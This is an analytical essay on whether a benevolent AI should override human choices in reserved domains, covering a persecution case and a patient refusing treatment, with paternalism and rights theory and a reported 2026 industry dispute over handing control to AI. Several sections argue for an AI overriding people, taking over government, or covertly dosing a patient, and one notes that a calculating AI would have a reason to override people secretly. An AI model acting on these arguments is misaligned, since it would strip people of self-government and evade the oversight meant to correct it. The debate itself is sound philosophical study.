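# When a benevolent AI should override human choices in domains reserved to humans

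## The dilemma, with two cases and a way to compare answers

Research on AI safety asks, among other things, how to give powerful systems goals that match human values. A value-aligned AI would care about what people value, including both their welfare and their freedom to run their own lives. These two values conflict when people freely choose something that ruins them or their neighbours. Suppose such an AI becomes powerful enough to settle most matters itself, but leaves some, such as local politics and personal life, to people. Those matters form a reserved domain, a set of decisions for people to settle even when the AI would decide otherwise. The dilemma is whether the AI should step in when people choose badly within that domain and it could stop them.

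The AI can override the decision, preventing or reversing it against the will of those who made it, or abstain and let it stand, whatever the result. Doctors face a similar choice with patients, and governments with neighbouring states, which is why much of the relevant argument comes from medical ethics and political philosophy. The AI's position differs in that it might answer to nobody able to stop it, whereas a doctor answers to courts and a government to voters and rivals.

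The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold separate two problems. The first, "getting started", is that people must tell the machines what to aim for, although people are confused about their own ideals and communities disagree. The second, the "destination" problem, arises even if the machines aim well. Machines that behave more ethically than people do would probably curb some human lapses, and people would lose some autonomy. For example, an AI might allocate a health system's resources more fairly and efficiently than people can, but senior doctors would lose some discretion. Price and Vold grant that losing the freedom to behave badly is often progress, as with the freedom to keep slaves, but they doubt that people want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo".

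A reserved domain is one attempt to solve the destination problem. The AI keeps its power but promises not to use it on certain matters. The dilemma is how much that promise should count when keeping it means that people die.

### The argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The AI values people's welfare.
2. The AI values people's self-government, and for that reason has left certain decisions to them.
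3. People are making one of those decisions in a way that will cause grave harm.
4. The AI can foresee the harm and can prevent it, but only by an override.
5. An override damages self-government, and abstention lets the harm happen.
6. So whatever the AI does, it betrays something it values.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the premises don't imply that the two losses are equal or that the AI does wrong whichever way it acts. Anyone with two values sometimes gives up some of one for more of the other. The undertaking in premise 2 makes this worse than an ordinary trade-off. If the AI lets decisions stand only while it can tolerate the results, people have only a permission that it can withdraw. This is true of every later decision too, including the many in which the AI never interferes. Abstaining also does harm beyond the case at hand. If an AI could have stopped a massacre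 at little risk to itself and let it happen, people have reason to wonder in what sense it cared about them.

The main answers treat the premises differently. Those who would have the AI intervene whenever it does more good than harm reweigh premise 2. They count self-government as one good among others, valuable largely for its effect on people's lives, so a big enough gain in welfare outweighs it. Those who would never override anyone by force dispute premise 5. They think self-government limits what the AI may do to people, however much good overriding them would do, so an AI that pleads, offers help and then stands back has suffered a loss without betraying anyone. Others accept every premise and defend a threshold, a condition that must hold before the AI may override. They try to fix in advance the kind, size or probability of harm at which welfare takes precedence.

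Two further objections concern premise 4. Some writers object to the AI having the power to prevent the harm at all, because they consider a power to interfere at will to be domination even if the AI never uses it. They think the mistake was made earlier, when somebody built or accepted an AI with that power. Others doubt that the AI can foresee the harm well enough to act on the forecast. Under premise 4, the AI can also prevent the harm "only by an override", and in practice much depends on whether that is true.

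### Two cases

The first case is political. A self-governing region has a large majority and a small minority, and the AI has left the region's politics to its inhabitants. Politicians and broadcasters begin to describe the minority as disloyal and dangerous. The regional assembly then votes, lawfully and with wide support, to make members of the minority register with the authorities. A year later it confiscates their homes and businesses. Armed militias form, officials tolerate them, and then the killing starts. There is no coup or rigged election, and most of the region's voters approve at every stage.

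The second case is personal. An adult refuses a treatment that would very probably cure an illness that will otherwise be fatal. Nobody has pressured the patient, the doctors have explained everything, and the patient has decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. The reason may be religious, or a settled judgement about what kind of life is worth having.

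The cases differ most obviously in who gets hurt. The patient's refusal is close to a self-regarding choice, one whose serious effects fall only on the chooser, although a family will grieve. In the region, the majority's choice kills members of the minority. This also complicates premise 2, because the minority is part of the region and has its own claim to self-government. Registration and confiscation strip its members of that claim long before anyone kills them. An override would damage the majority's self-government but might rescue the minority's, so even an AI that cared only about self-government would have a reason to act. It would have no such reason in the patient's case, unless we count the decisions the patient would go on to make if kept alive.

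The two cases also differ in what is uncertain. Everyone outside the region would agree that the killing is a grave harm, but when the hostile speech begins, nobody knows whether killing will follow, because hostile speech is common and mass killing is rare. Better prediction would help a great deal there. It would hardly help with the patient, because the AI may already be almost certain that refusal means death. The open question is whether a longer life, obtained by force, would be better for the patient by the patient's own standards.

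### Responses from mildest to strongest

Override and abstention are the ends of a range of responses. The table orders six of them by how much of the decision each takes away from people.

| Response | In the region | With the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Publish what registration has led to elsewhere, and what the AI expects | Explain the illness, the treatment and the likely course of each choice |
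| Persuade | Argue publicly against the measures | Argue for accepting treatment, and address the patient's reasons |
| Refuse help | Decline to build the register or value the confiscated property | Decline to assist with arrangements for the refusal |
| Help people leave | Offer the minority transport, money and a place to settle | Help the patient get away from anyone whose influence is in doubt |
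| Block one act | Disable the register, or disarm one militia | Have doctors give the treatment once, despite the refusal |
| Take over the decision | Suspend the assembly and govern in its place | Assume authority over the patient's medical care |

Blocking an act and taking over the decision are clearly overrides, while the four milder responses are not, at least on paper. Someone who rejects all use of force can accept all four. But whether a milder response amounts to an override depends on how much power the AI has. If the AI runs the region's records, payments and electricity, its refusal to help works as a veto, because the assembly has no other way to carry out its law. Helping people leave becomes an override once the region forbids them to go. Persuasion may become one too, because an AI that understands its listeners far better than they understand themselves might persuade almost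 anyone. Price and Vold worry about this when they imagine machines so skilled at limiting people's options "that we don't notice the fences".

The mild responses also work better in the region's case than in the patient's. Helping the minority to leave could save most of the lives at stake and would still let the majority keep its laws, though it would reward the majority by emptying the homes it wanted. The patient cannot escape the illness by leaving, so if explanation and argument fail, few options remain between respecting the refusal and forcing the treatment.

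### A formula for comparing the answers

A small illustrative calculation helps show what the positions disagree about. Its numbers are invented, and it does not come from any published work.

Let *p* be the probability that the choice will lead to the harm if the AI abstains. Let *H* be the harm that an override would avert. Let *E* be the cost of a false alarm, meaning an override of a choice that would not have led to the harm feared, and let *A* be the cost to self-government of any override, mistaken or not. All three costs are in the same units. Assume for now that the override works. With probability *p* it averts *H*; with probability 1 − *p* it costs *E* for nothing; and it costs *A* either way. The expected gain is therefore *pH* − (1 − *p*)*E* − *A*, and this is above zero when

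*p* > (*E* + *A*) / (*H* + *E*).

| Harm averted (*H*) | Cost of a false alarm (*E*) | Cost to self-government (*A*) | Override pays when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 27% |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 55% |
| 100 | 10 | 100 or more | never |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 75% |

Someone who gives self-government no weight of its own sets *A* at zero and would have the AI override at a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Someone who would never override sets *A* at least as high as *H*, or refuses to put the two on one scale, which has the same practical result. Threshold views fall between these two positions. The bottom row of the table applies the formula when a milder response is available. If evacuation would already prevent 70 of the 100 units of harm, only the remaining 30 count in favor of an override, and the AI needs to be 75% sure before overriding.

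A low threshold leads to many mistaken overrides. Suppose the threshold is 27% and the AI overrides ten decisions, each with a 30% chance of ending in disaster. On average, seven of the ten would have been harmless. The people in those seven cases would have lost control of their affairs without any benefit, and they couldn't know this because the override removed the evidence. The threshold rises if overrides might fail. If an override succeeds only half the time, *H* in the formula falls to 50 and the threshold rises from 27% to 50%.

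The formula shows why timing is difficult in the region. At the stage of hostile speech, *H* is still 100, but *p* may be only 10%, so the AI waits. By the time the militias are killing people, *p* may be 90%. If 40 units of harm have already happened, *H* has dropped to 60 and the threshold is 43%. Since *p* is now well above the threshold, the AI acts, but too late for many of the people it wanted to protect. For the patient, *p* is close to one from the start, so false alarms hardly matter and the AI mainly has to compare *A* with *H*, but the patient disputes the value of *H*.

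The formula deliberately leaves out at least one thing, the harm done by the AI merely having the power. It counts only the harm of using it, but a person who objects to the AI having the power will say that much of the harm to people comes before any override. That earlier harm cannot affect when the AI should act, but it does bear on whether people should let any AI gain such power. The heads of several AI companies argued publicly about a related question in late 2026.

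### The dispute of November and December 2026

The subject was handover, deliberately giving AI systems final authority over some or all collective decisions. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had raised it at Harvard in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies, and that people accepted it because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", whether or not they thought it good. Ball published the lecture on OpenAI's website on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were the author's own.

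*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an unnamed employee of a large AI lab who had this attitude. The employee expected humanity to end up ruled by a hopefully benevolent AI, and did not prefer that outcome but thought it much better than everyone dying. One anonymous conversation is poor evidence of how common the view is, but it does show that some people who accept a handover are comparing it with extinction. They might judge it differently if they compared it with continued self-government.

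On 25 November the news site Axios linked the argument to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources for "a common view inside Anthropic" that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions told Mills that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority safely. Mills summarizes the reasoning of "Amodei and others" as follows: once AI can demonstrably cure diseases, prevent disasters or "safeguard humans from harming themselves" better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. That comes close to the case for treating the patient by force, but it is a reporter's account of what other people think, and Mills quotes nobody making the argument in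 those terms.

Mills also collected remarks that Amodei had made in public:

- In a February interview with The New York Times, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI.
- In November 2024 Amodei predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order humans around. The subject was research groups, in which AI systems would take the place of the supervising professor.
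- An essay from 2024 sketched one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people, perhaps on a basis derived from human values.

Another remark points the other way and bears most directly on reserved domains. Amodei has said that there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge". Mills paraphrases the rest of his thought as being that people should stay in charge of these matters even if they make worse decisions. If the paraphrase is fair, Amodei accepts that self-government is worth some loss of welfare, which means that *A* in the formula is above zero, though how far above is unclear from the remark.

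Amodei answered on X the same day. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and writing that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" to gain efficiency or security. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, adds that Amodei compared the question with old arguments over autocracy, saying that central authority might decide more efficiently but that this would not justify giving up self-determination. Taken literally, "never" puts *A* above any *H* where government is concerned, so an AI should not take over the region however badly the region behaved. It is hard to tell whether Amodei had such a case in mind.

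The reply separated governing from doing tasks. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and described his view as "mixed" on letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. A second Axios article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), quotes his complaint that some rival executives repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Separating governing from tasks resolves the case of the self-driving car. It helps less with the patient, because carrying out a medical task and overruling a person can be the same act.

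Commentators disagree about whether Amodei's reply matches his record. BNN Bloomberg notes that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Castro reports that Axios stood by its story. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the reply consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. The closest thing to a counterexample was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation, which Mowshowitz doubts went through full company approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, raises a different objection, that a democratic process would begin by asking the public whether to build such systems at all. The public quotations support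 a narrower claim than the headline one. Amodei has favoured handing over particular functions, some of them large, and has said in his own words that he opposes government by AI.

Rival executives had already stated their opposition. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told The New York Times on 18 November that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed giving AI control would be a "terrible idea". Altman added that the two differed over the risks and how to prevent it. According to BNN Bloomberg, he also said that a cure for cancer, offered in exchange for all human agency over the future, would be "a terrible sales pitch". Altman and Amodei thus rejected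 handing government to AI in nearly the same words.

Altman and Brockman went further on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, a signed OpenAI statement that proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reasoning that even a "perfectly aligned AI" vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. Altman and Brockman grant the value-aligned AI of premise 1 but aim to stop it from acquiring the power in premise 4. They would loosen the limits as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow.

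Handover also has open defenders, including the writer Scott Alexander. Mowshowitz does not like the idea, but argues that the companies have nothing better. He says that, apart from not building superintelligent AI at all, every alternative he knows of is worse or too unstable to last.

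## The case for intervening whenever it would do more good

The simplest answer to the dilemma is that the AI should override a decision whenever it expects this to do more good than harm, with every harm counted. A reserved domain is then a working arrangement that allows exceptions. The AI leaves the region's politics to its inhabitants because they usually manage well enough and dislike interference, but it intervenes when those reasons are too weak in a particular case. This view is easiest to defend when the override would prevent the most severe harms.

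### Standing by during a massacre

Suppose militias in a region have started killing people, and an AI could disable their weapons and vehicles within an hour at almost no risk to anyone. The AI knows what is happening, and nobody else can get there in time. A person in that position who did nothing would deserve some of the blame for the deaths, even though the killers would deserve most of it.

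People who fail to help usually have an excuse, such as fear, uncertainty about what was happening, or too little power to make a difference. A powerful AI has few of these excuses, and it may have made the victims' position worse. If the region has no army because the AI keeps the peace, or if neighbouring states stayed out because they expected the AI to act, the minority has less protection than it would have had without the AI. The AI has then helped to make the victims defenceless, so it is misleading to call its abstention a mere omission.

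The AI's promise to leave the region's politics alone does not excuse it from protecting the minority, because the majority can waive only its own protection, not that of the people it is about to attack. The members of the minority never agreed to be left to their neighbours, and nobody choosing which decisions to reserve for humans would include the decision to kill them.

This argument strongly supports stopping a massacre, but a rule of intervening whenever it helps covers much more. Many people who believe in firm limits on force also accept force in defence of someone under attack. A bystander who trips a gunman takes nothing the gunman had a right to. A defender of the general rule also has to show that self-government has no special standing, so that the reasoning that allows the AI to disarm a militia would also allow it to correct a wasteful budget.

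### The state as a provider of services

One argument for this starts with what governments are for. People want a state to keep the peace, settle disputes, build roads and care for the sick. If the state is a provider of services, citizens have reason to keep it only while it provides them well, much as a town has reason to keep its water company. On this view, a better provider may take over, whether or not it is human.

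Scott Alexander's defence of handover, in the October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*, fits this picture of the state. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Alexander separates two ideas that critics tend to confuse. Successionism holds that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety rejects it. Handoverism, which Alexander finds plausible, holds that people should go on putting their own interests first, but that aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best. These AIs would be like trustees, who control money for somebody else's benefit.

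Alexander describes five versions of AI rule, most of them limited. In the version called "God", people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to arrange things as it sees fit. Teslo quotes Alexander as saying that he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". The proposal depends on full alignment, which is a demanding condition. Despain Zhou (2026), who opposes handover, also describes it in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* as a plan for an AI with godlike benevolence as well as godlike intelligence. No domain would be reserved to humans at the outset. An AI that valued people's freedom might reserve some on its first day, but people would hold them only because the AI had chosen to grant them.

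Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, and asks where most of humanity would consent to the arrangement. In principle, they could do so in a worldwide referendum. Later generations would have had no vote in it. Most people alive today didn't vote on their constitutions either, but they can amend them, and it is hard to see how later generations would amend a godlike AI. The comparison with services fails for the same reason, since a town can dismiss its water company and a court can remove a trustee.

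The service picture also leaves out that states make decisions in their citizens' name. People who lose a vote often accept the result because they had a say in it, and they can try again at the next election. An AI might reach the same decision, or a better one, without giving them that reason to accept it, though this would not matter to someone who cares only about the quality of roads and hospitals.

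### Choices that defeat the chooser's own goals

The philosopher Sarah Conly makes a similar case about private life in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She defends coercive paternalism, meaning laws that force people to do what is good for them. She argues that people respect each other's choices because they assume that adults are rational and well suited to running their own lives. Psychology and behavioural economics give ample evidence that this is often untrue. People eat, borrow and smoke in ways that defeat their own goals, so a law that prevents such choices can help them get what they want.

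Conly's opening example is a man about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. She would warn him, and if he did not believe the warning, she would grab his arm. She says that letting him drink out of respect for his decision would be "gratuitous cruelty". She thinks many other choices are essentially like this one. Most smokers probably wish they didn't smoke, yet about 20% of American adults still smoked when she wrote, despite public education and high prices. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants reduce their portions, raise compulsory savings and limit personal debt.

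Smoking is a harder case than antifreeze because the smoker, unlike the man with the glass, generally knows the facts. Many philosophers would therefore allow soft paternalism, which interferes for a person's good only when the choice is uninformed, coerced or made without mental capacity, and reject hard paternalism, which interferes even when the choice is informed and voluntary. Conly replies that nobody has a neutral account of what being informed means. A motorcyclist who rides without a helmet knows it is dangerous, but may never have pictured life after a brain injury. Conly says people "sort of know" such things. She finds the line between gentle and forceful methods just as blurred, because a tax that makes cigarettes unaffordable has the same effect as a ban.

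Conly gives up on these lines and judges a paternalistic measure only by whether people gain more from it than they lose, including psychological and social losses. In private life, that amounts to intervening whenever it helps, and it makes *A* in the formula one more loss to estimate. But a difference can be worth respecting even without a sharp line. Being informed is a matter of degree, yet a patient who has discussed a refusal with doctors for weeks is much better informed than a man with a mislabelled glass.

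Conly wants an elected government, rather than experts, to pass these laws. She argues that bad reasoning gives no group a claim to rule the others, because all groups share the weakness. That argument gives little reason to reject rule by an AI that doesn't share it, though such an AI may well make errors of its own. Keeping her conclusion about democracy would then require a different reason, such as the importance of being able to vote out whoever restricts you. Laws also differ from overrides, because citizens can debate a smoking ban beforehand, know what it forbids and later repeal it, while an override undoes one person's decision after the person has made it. Conly's argument therefore gives more support to an AI that helps legislators draft such laws than to one that enforces its own.

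### What people would want on reflection

Conly mostly judges choices by goals that people already have. A more ambitious standard is what they would want if they knew more and thought better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed such a standard for a very powerful AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In a simple case with one person, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. If the AI gives him box A, it follows his request but he doesn't get the diamond he wanted.

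Yudkowsky extends this to everyone. The AI would extrapolate humanity's wishes by trying to predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then look for coherence, meaning places where the extrapolated wishes agree. It would act where agreement was strong and the prediction reliable, and otherwise hold back. It would need less agreement to prevent something that people would predictably regret than to steer them towards one particular future. Yudkowsky intended the procedure as a way of getting started, not as a permanent government. If humanity's extrapolated wish was for some other arrangement, the AI would replace the procedure with that.

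An AI following this procedure might stay out of people's affairs more than its designers expected, because people have wishes about interference too. Better-informed people might still want to make their own mistakes, perhaps because they would take little pride in a life in which an AI prevented every failure. They might want protection from extinction and massacre but not from bad local governments. Their wishes, rather than the AI's preferences, would then define a reserved domain, and the AI would abstain there even when it expected a worse result. But the extrapolation could instead favour interference in matters where people now insist on being left alone. People can't tell in advance which it will be, so the procedure doesn't guarantee that the AI will respect a particular refusal.

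It is also unclear how far the AI should extrapolate. Suppose the patient refuses treatment for religious reasons and the religion is false. A patient who "knew more" might lose the faith and accept the treatment. The actual patient would probably regard that person as a stranger, and would not feel served by an AI that obeyed the stranger. Yudkowsky calls this problem distance, which is roughly how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to people as they are now. Fred's wish for box B is a short distance away, since he would agree as soon as somebody opened the boxes. The wish of a patient without the faith may be so far away that no explanation would persuade the actual patient.

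### AIs that revise their moral views

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) would let the AI move even further from what people now value. It was a personal guest post in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, where the pseudonymous author was a visiting scholar. Bentham's Bulldog argues that AIs could surpass people in virtue, because evolution does not select for morality as such, while AI developers can aim for it. AIs could also be more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with the decisions that rapid technological change will require. Bentham's Bulldog would already prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, if the model were coherent enough to do the job.

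The argument for letting these AIs change their values starts from the cost of moral mistakes. Totalism, for example, measures a population's welfare by the total, so a vast number of barely happy lives could be the best possible outcome. On a critical-level theory, an extra life is good only if its welfare is above some level, and the same population might be actively bad. A civilisation that spread across space on the wrong theory could lose nearly everything worth having. Bentham's Bulldog compares three futures:

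- an optimal world, which follows the right set of values;
- a compromise world, which follows a bargain among reasonable values;
- an unguided world, which follows no particular set, and which the author expects if people stay in charge.

The author guesses that the compromise world has less than a tenth of the optimal world's value, and that the unguided world has less than a tenth of the compromise world's. Together, these guesses put the value of the unguided, human-run future below 1% of the best one's. The case for urgency depends entirely on these guesses, and the author leaves much of the argument for them to later pieces.

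If there are no moral facts to discover, Bentham's Bulldog would have the AI act as a parliament of the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. If half of people would end up as totalists, 30% would hold that only effects on particular people matter, and 20% would accept a critical level, the AI would give the theories those weights. This resembles Yudkowsky's proposal but would lead to more intervention, because Yudkowsky's AI holds back where extrapolated wishes conflict, while a parliament can always settle the conflict by a vote.

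Bentham's Bulldog does not want to hand control to AIs yet. The handover should wait for strong evidence that they have no hidden motives. They should also be good at philosophy, willing to change their minds, stable in their preferences and vastly more intelligent than people, with a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company. But an AI that is willing to change its mind may not keep a promise to leave something alone. An AI built in a slave-owning society ought to be able to work out that slavery is wrong, but the same ability to revise its moral views would let it reject the view that people should run their own local politics.

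Bentham's Bulldog answers the worry that a handover would disenfranchise people by saying that the default future may disenfranchise a far larger number of digital minds. The post also suggests a compromise in which people keep control of nearby resources while AIs direct distant ones towards whatever is most valuable. This compromise makes the argument less relevant to the dilemma. If nearly all the value at stake is far out in space, then on the author's own view the AI would lose little value by leaving the Earth's politics to people. The argument may support AI authority over other galaxies, but it gives an AI little reason to overrule an assembly or a patient on Earth.

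Bentham's Bulldog makes another reply that does apply to the region, which is that on several plausible views, a decision-making system is only as good as its decisions, whoever has a say in them. The author adds that representative democracy is already a kind of handover, because voters give power to politicians. But voters can also take that power back, and most of them would probably think this was the point of the arrangement.

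### Whether anything is still reserved

All these arguments seem to leave people with no more than a permission that the AI can withdraw whenever it disagrees.

The usual reply is that the AI's calculation includes the value of freedom itself, so the AI will often let a choice stand that it thinks is wrong. Suppose the regional assembly votes to pay for a festival instead of new drains, and the AI estimates the resulting harm at 10 units. If a false alarm would do 10 units of harm and overriding the vote would do 20 units of harm to self-government, the formula gives a threshold of 150%. No probability can reach that, so the AI abstains even if it is certain that the assembly is wrong. On this view, people would keep control of most minor decisions and quite a few important ones.

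A defender can also count how the threat of overrides affects the decisions that the AI never touches. In another invented example, people in the region make 1,000 decisions a year, and overriding five of them would gain 40 units each, or 200 in all. But because people know that the AI may undo any decision, they plan less and take less responsibility, which loses half a unit per decision, or 500 in all. The AI would do more good by promising never to override and keeping its word. A calculation can therefore support a firm reserved domain without giving that domain special standing from the start.

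Such a promise holds only while keeping it does more good than breaking it. If one massacre would do 1,000 units of harm, the AI does more good by breaking the promise to prevent it. An override that nobody notices also does nothing to discourage planning, so an AI that counted only the effects on people's confidence would have reason to override them secretly. To avoid this result, the defender has to count the loss of control as bad in itself, whether or not people find out. The promise also covers less as AI improves. Better forecasting leads to fewer false alarms, and better intervention reduces the damage each override does. More overrides then pass the test, and the reserved domain shrinks even though the people in it have done nothing to lose it.

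Defenders of such intervention can fairly point out that nobody is fully sovereign now. Governments forbid adults to do many things, courts can declare a person incompetent, and central governments sometimes suspend local ones. If a permission that somebody else can withdraw is not self-government, few people have ever governed themselves. But citizens of a democracy have some influence over when that permission can be withdrawn. An AI that decided by its own calculation would give them that influence only if it expected good results.

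### Whether hypothetical consent is consent

Even if people would agree to the AI's intervention after thinking about it properly, they have not actually agreed to it. If you drive off in your neighbour's car without asking, she can complain even if she admits that she would have lent it to you. What people would have said matters most when nobody can ask them. Doctors treat an unconscious patient according to what the patient would have wanted, and they stop guessing when the patient wakes up. In both running cases, the people can be asked and have already given their answer.

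A defender of Yudkowsky's proposal can stop appealing to consent and treat the extrapolated wish as a way of finding out what is good for people by their own standards. That is more honest, but it turns the proposal into a theory of welfare, and the AI still needs a reason to impose what is good for people on them. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if you know you would pursue something after wiser reflection, you have a reason to pursue it now. That may be true, but your having a reason to change your mind doesn't by itself permit someone else to act as if you had already changed it.

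### The two cases

Under this view, the AI would act earlier in the region than the argument from massacre alone would justify. Once the assembly confiscates the minority's property, the AI no longer has to predict the harm, so the probability is close to one. If the AI values that harm at 40 units, and the harms of intervening are the same as before, the threshold for acting is 60%. The loss to self-government may even be less than 20 units, because returning the property restores some of the minority's control over its own life. The AI would choose the least harmful response that worked, so it would sooner block the confiscation than suspend the assembly. It would also have to count the later effects of intervening. If the minority would need protection from its neighbours for the next thirty years, a single limited override could turn into a long occupation, and evacuation might look better.

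Whether this view supports forcing treatment on the patient depends on why the patient refuses and how the AI measures welfare. Conly would save people from grave harm when they choose it only because of an error in thinking. A patient who dreads the first weeks of treatment and barely thinks about the years afterwards may be making such an error. But a patient who refuses because of a settled view of what life is worth having need not be making one, and forced treatment would not serve that patient's own goals. If the AI measures welfare by happiness instead, it may reach the opposite answer, because a patient who survives might come to be glad of it. The rule of doing the most good doesn't settle whether to measure welfare by happiness or by the patient's goals.

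Even an AI that measured welfare by happiness would count some harms against forced treatment. It is frightening, may have to be repeated for months, and may lead other patients to avoid hospitals once they hear of it. Most of these harms depend on the state of medicine. If a single tasteless dose cured the illness and the AI could slip it into the patient's tea, there would be no fear, repetition or publicity, and the only remaining objection would be that the patient had refused.

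## The case for never overriding people by force

For some people, a patient's refusal of a cure is reason enough for an AI not to slip it into the patient's tea, even if the patient would live for decades and never find out. They regard reserved domains as limits on what the AI may do in pursuit of any good, including freedom, so it may not weigh them against the good that an override would do.

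### Rights as limits on action

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of such limits in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he called them side constraints. A goal is something to achieve as fully as possible, while a side constraint rules out certain ways of pursuing any goal. Notes on Nozick from Pomona College illustrate this with a sheriff who could save many innocent people by killing one. The sheriff should kill if protecting the innocent is only a goal, but if the innocent person's right is a side constraint, the sheriff must find another way to save the others or fail to save them.

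The sheriff faces no dilemma, because he can always obey a rule against killing by not killing. An AI with a rule against overriding people would be in the same position.

A side constraint differs from a goal with a very large weight. Suppose an AI's only goal is to minimise the number of overrides in the world, and a regional assembly is about to overturn the decisions of ten towns. The AI would override the assembly to prevent ten other overrides. Nozick rejected this kind of trade. His example, as the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) retells it, is violating one innocent person's rights to stop a mob from violating the rights of many. He thought anyone who accepts the trade has misunderstood what a side constraint is. In terms of the formula, Nozick refuses to do the calculation at all, rather than setting *A*, the harm to self-government, at some enormous value.

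Nozick's reason is that people are separate. If you have a painful operation now to be healthy later, you suffer the pain and get the benefit, but your neighbour's gain doesn't compensate you when an AI harms you to help them. This explains why the AI may not sacrifice one person for another, but it doesn't rule out forced treatment, which is supposed to benefit the person who suffers it. To rule out force for a person's own good, Nozick wrote, we must also stress that each individual has a life of their own to lead, so the patient's right to refuse rests on that further claim.

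Nozick's theory protects the region's assembly much less. It forbids aggression but permits defensive force against someone who is a threat. He also pointed out that nations, unlike individuals, contain people whom outsiders might legitimately defend. An AI that followed him could disarm the militias, although it could not treat the patient. The theory does not settle whether the AI could cut the power to a district with a hospital if that were the only way to stop the militias, because the hospital's patients threaten nobody. Nozick discussed similar cases, such as innocent people strapped to the front of an attacker's tanks, and left them unresolved.

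It is also unclear how strict the constraint should be. Side constraints have a stronger and a weaker form, and *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick slides illicitly from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of people may limit what the welfare of others can justify without ruling out every override. Nozick himself allowed that a constraint may not seem absolute when breaking it would save people from excruciating suffering. Anyone who accepts that exception holds a threshold view, though the threshold may be very high.

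### Two readers and one book

A binding domain can leave everyone worse off by their own standards, even when nobody is violent or mistaken. The economist Amartya Sen proved a version of this in 1970.

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the idea that a society that respects liberty should let you decide personal matters, such as whether you paint your walls pink or sleep on your back, even if a majority objects. He requires only a little of this liberty. At least two people must each have one pair of outcomes where their own preference decides society's. He adds the Pareto principle, that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too. He also requires that the method for deriving society's preferences work whatever preferences people have.

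Sen's example involves a prudish man, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it or nobody does. In Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), Lewd would enjoy the book but would enjoy corrupting Prude even more. Prude wants nobody to read it, but thinks it less dangerous in his own hands than in Lewd's.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
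|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The conflict takes three steps:

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business. He prefers nobody, so society should prefer nobody reading it to Prude reading it.
2. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's business. He wants to read it, so society should prefer Lewd reading it to nobody reading it.
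3. Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle society should prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it.

These preferences form a cycle, as Econlib also explains. Nobody reading ranks above Prude reading, which ranks above Lewd reading, which ranks above nobody reading. Whatever society picks, another outcome ranks higher under one of its own rules. Since the method has to work for every set of preferences, this one counterexample proves that no such method exists. A cycle also arises when the two men's protected choices have no outcome in common, as in a version with four outcomes that Nozick described.

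The theorem implies that an AI that promises to leave certain choices to people and also to give them whatever they unanimously prefer cannot always keep both promises. The usual objection to weighing welfare against rights, that one person loses so that another can gain, doesn't apply here, because both readers prefer the outcome that their rights prevent.

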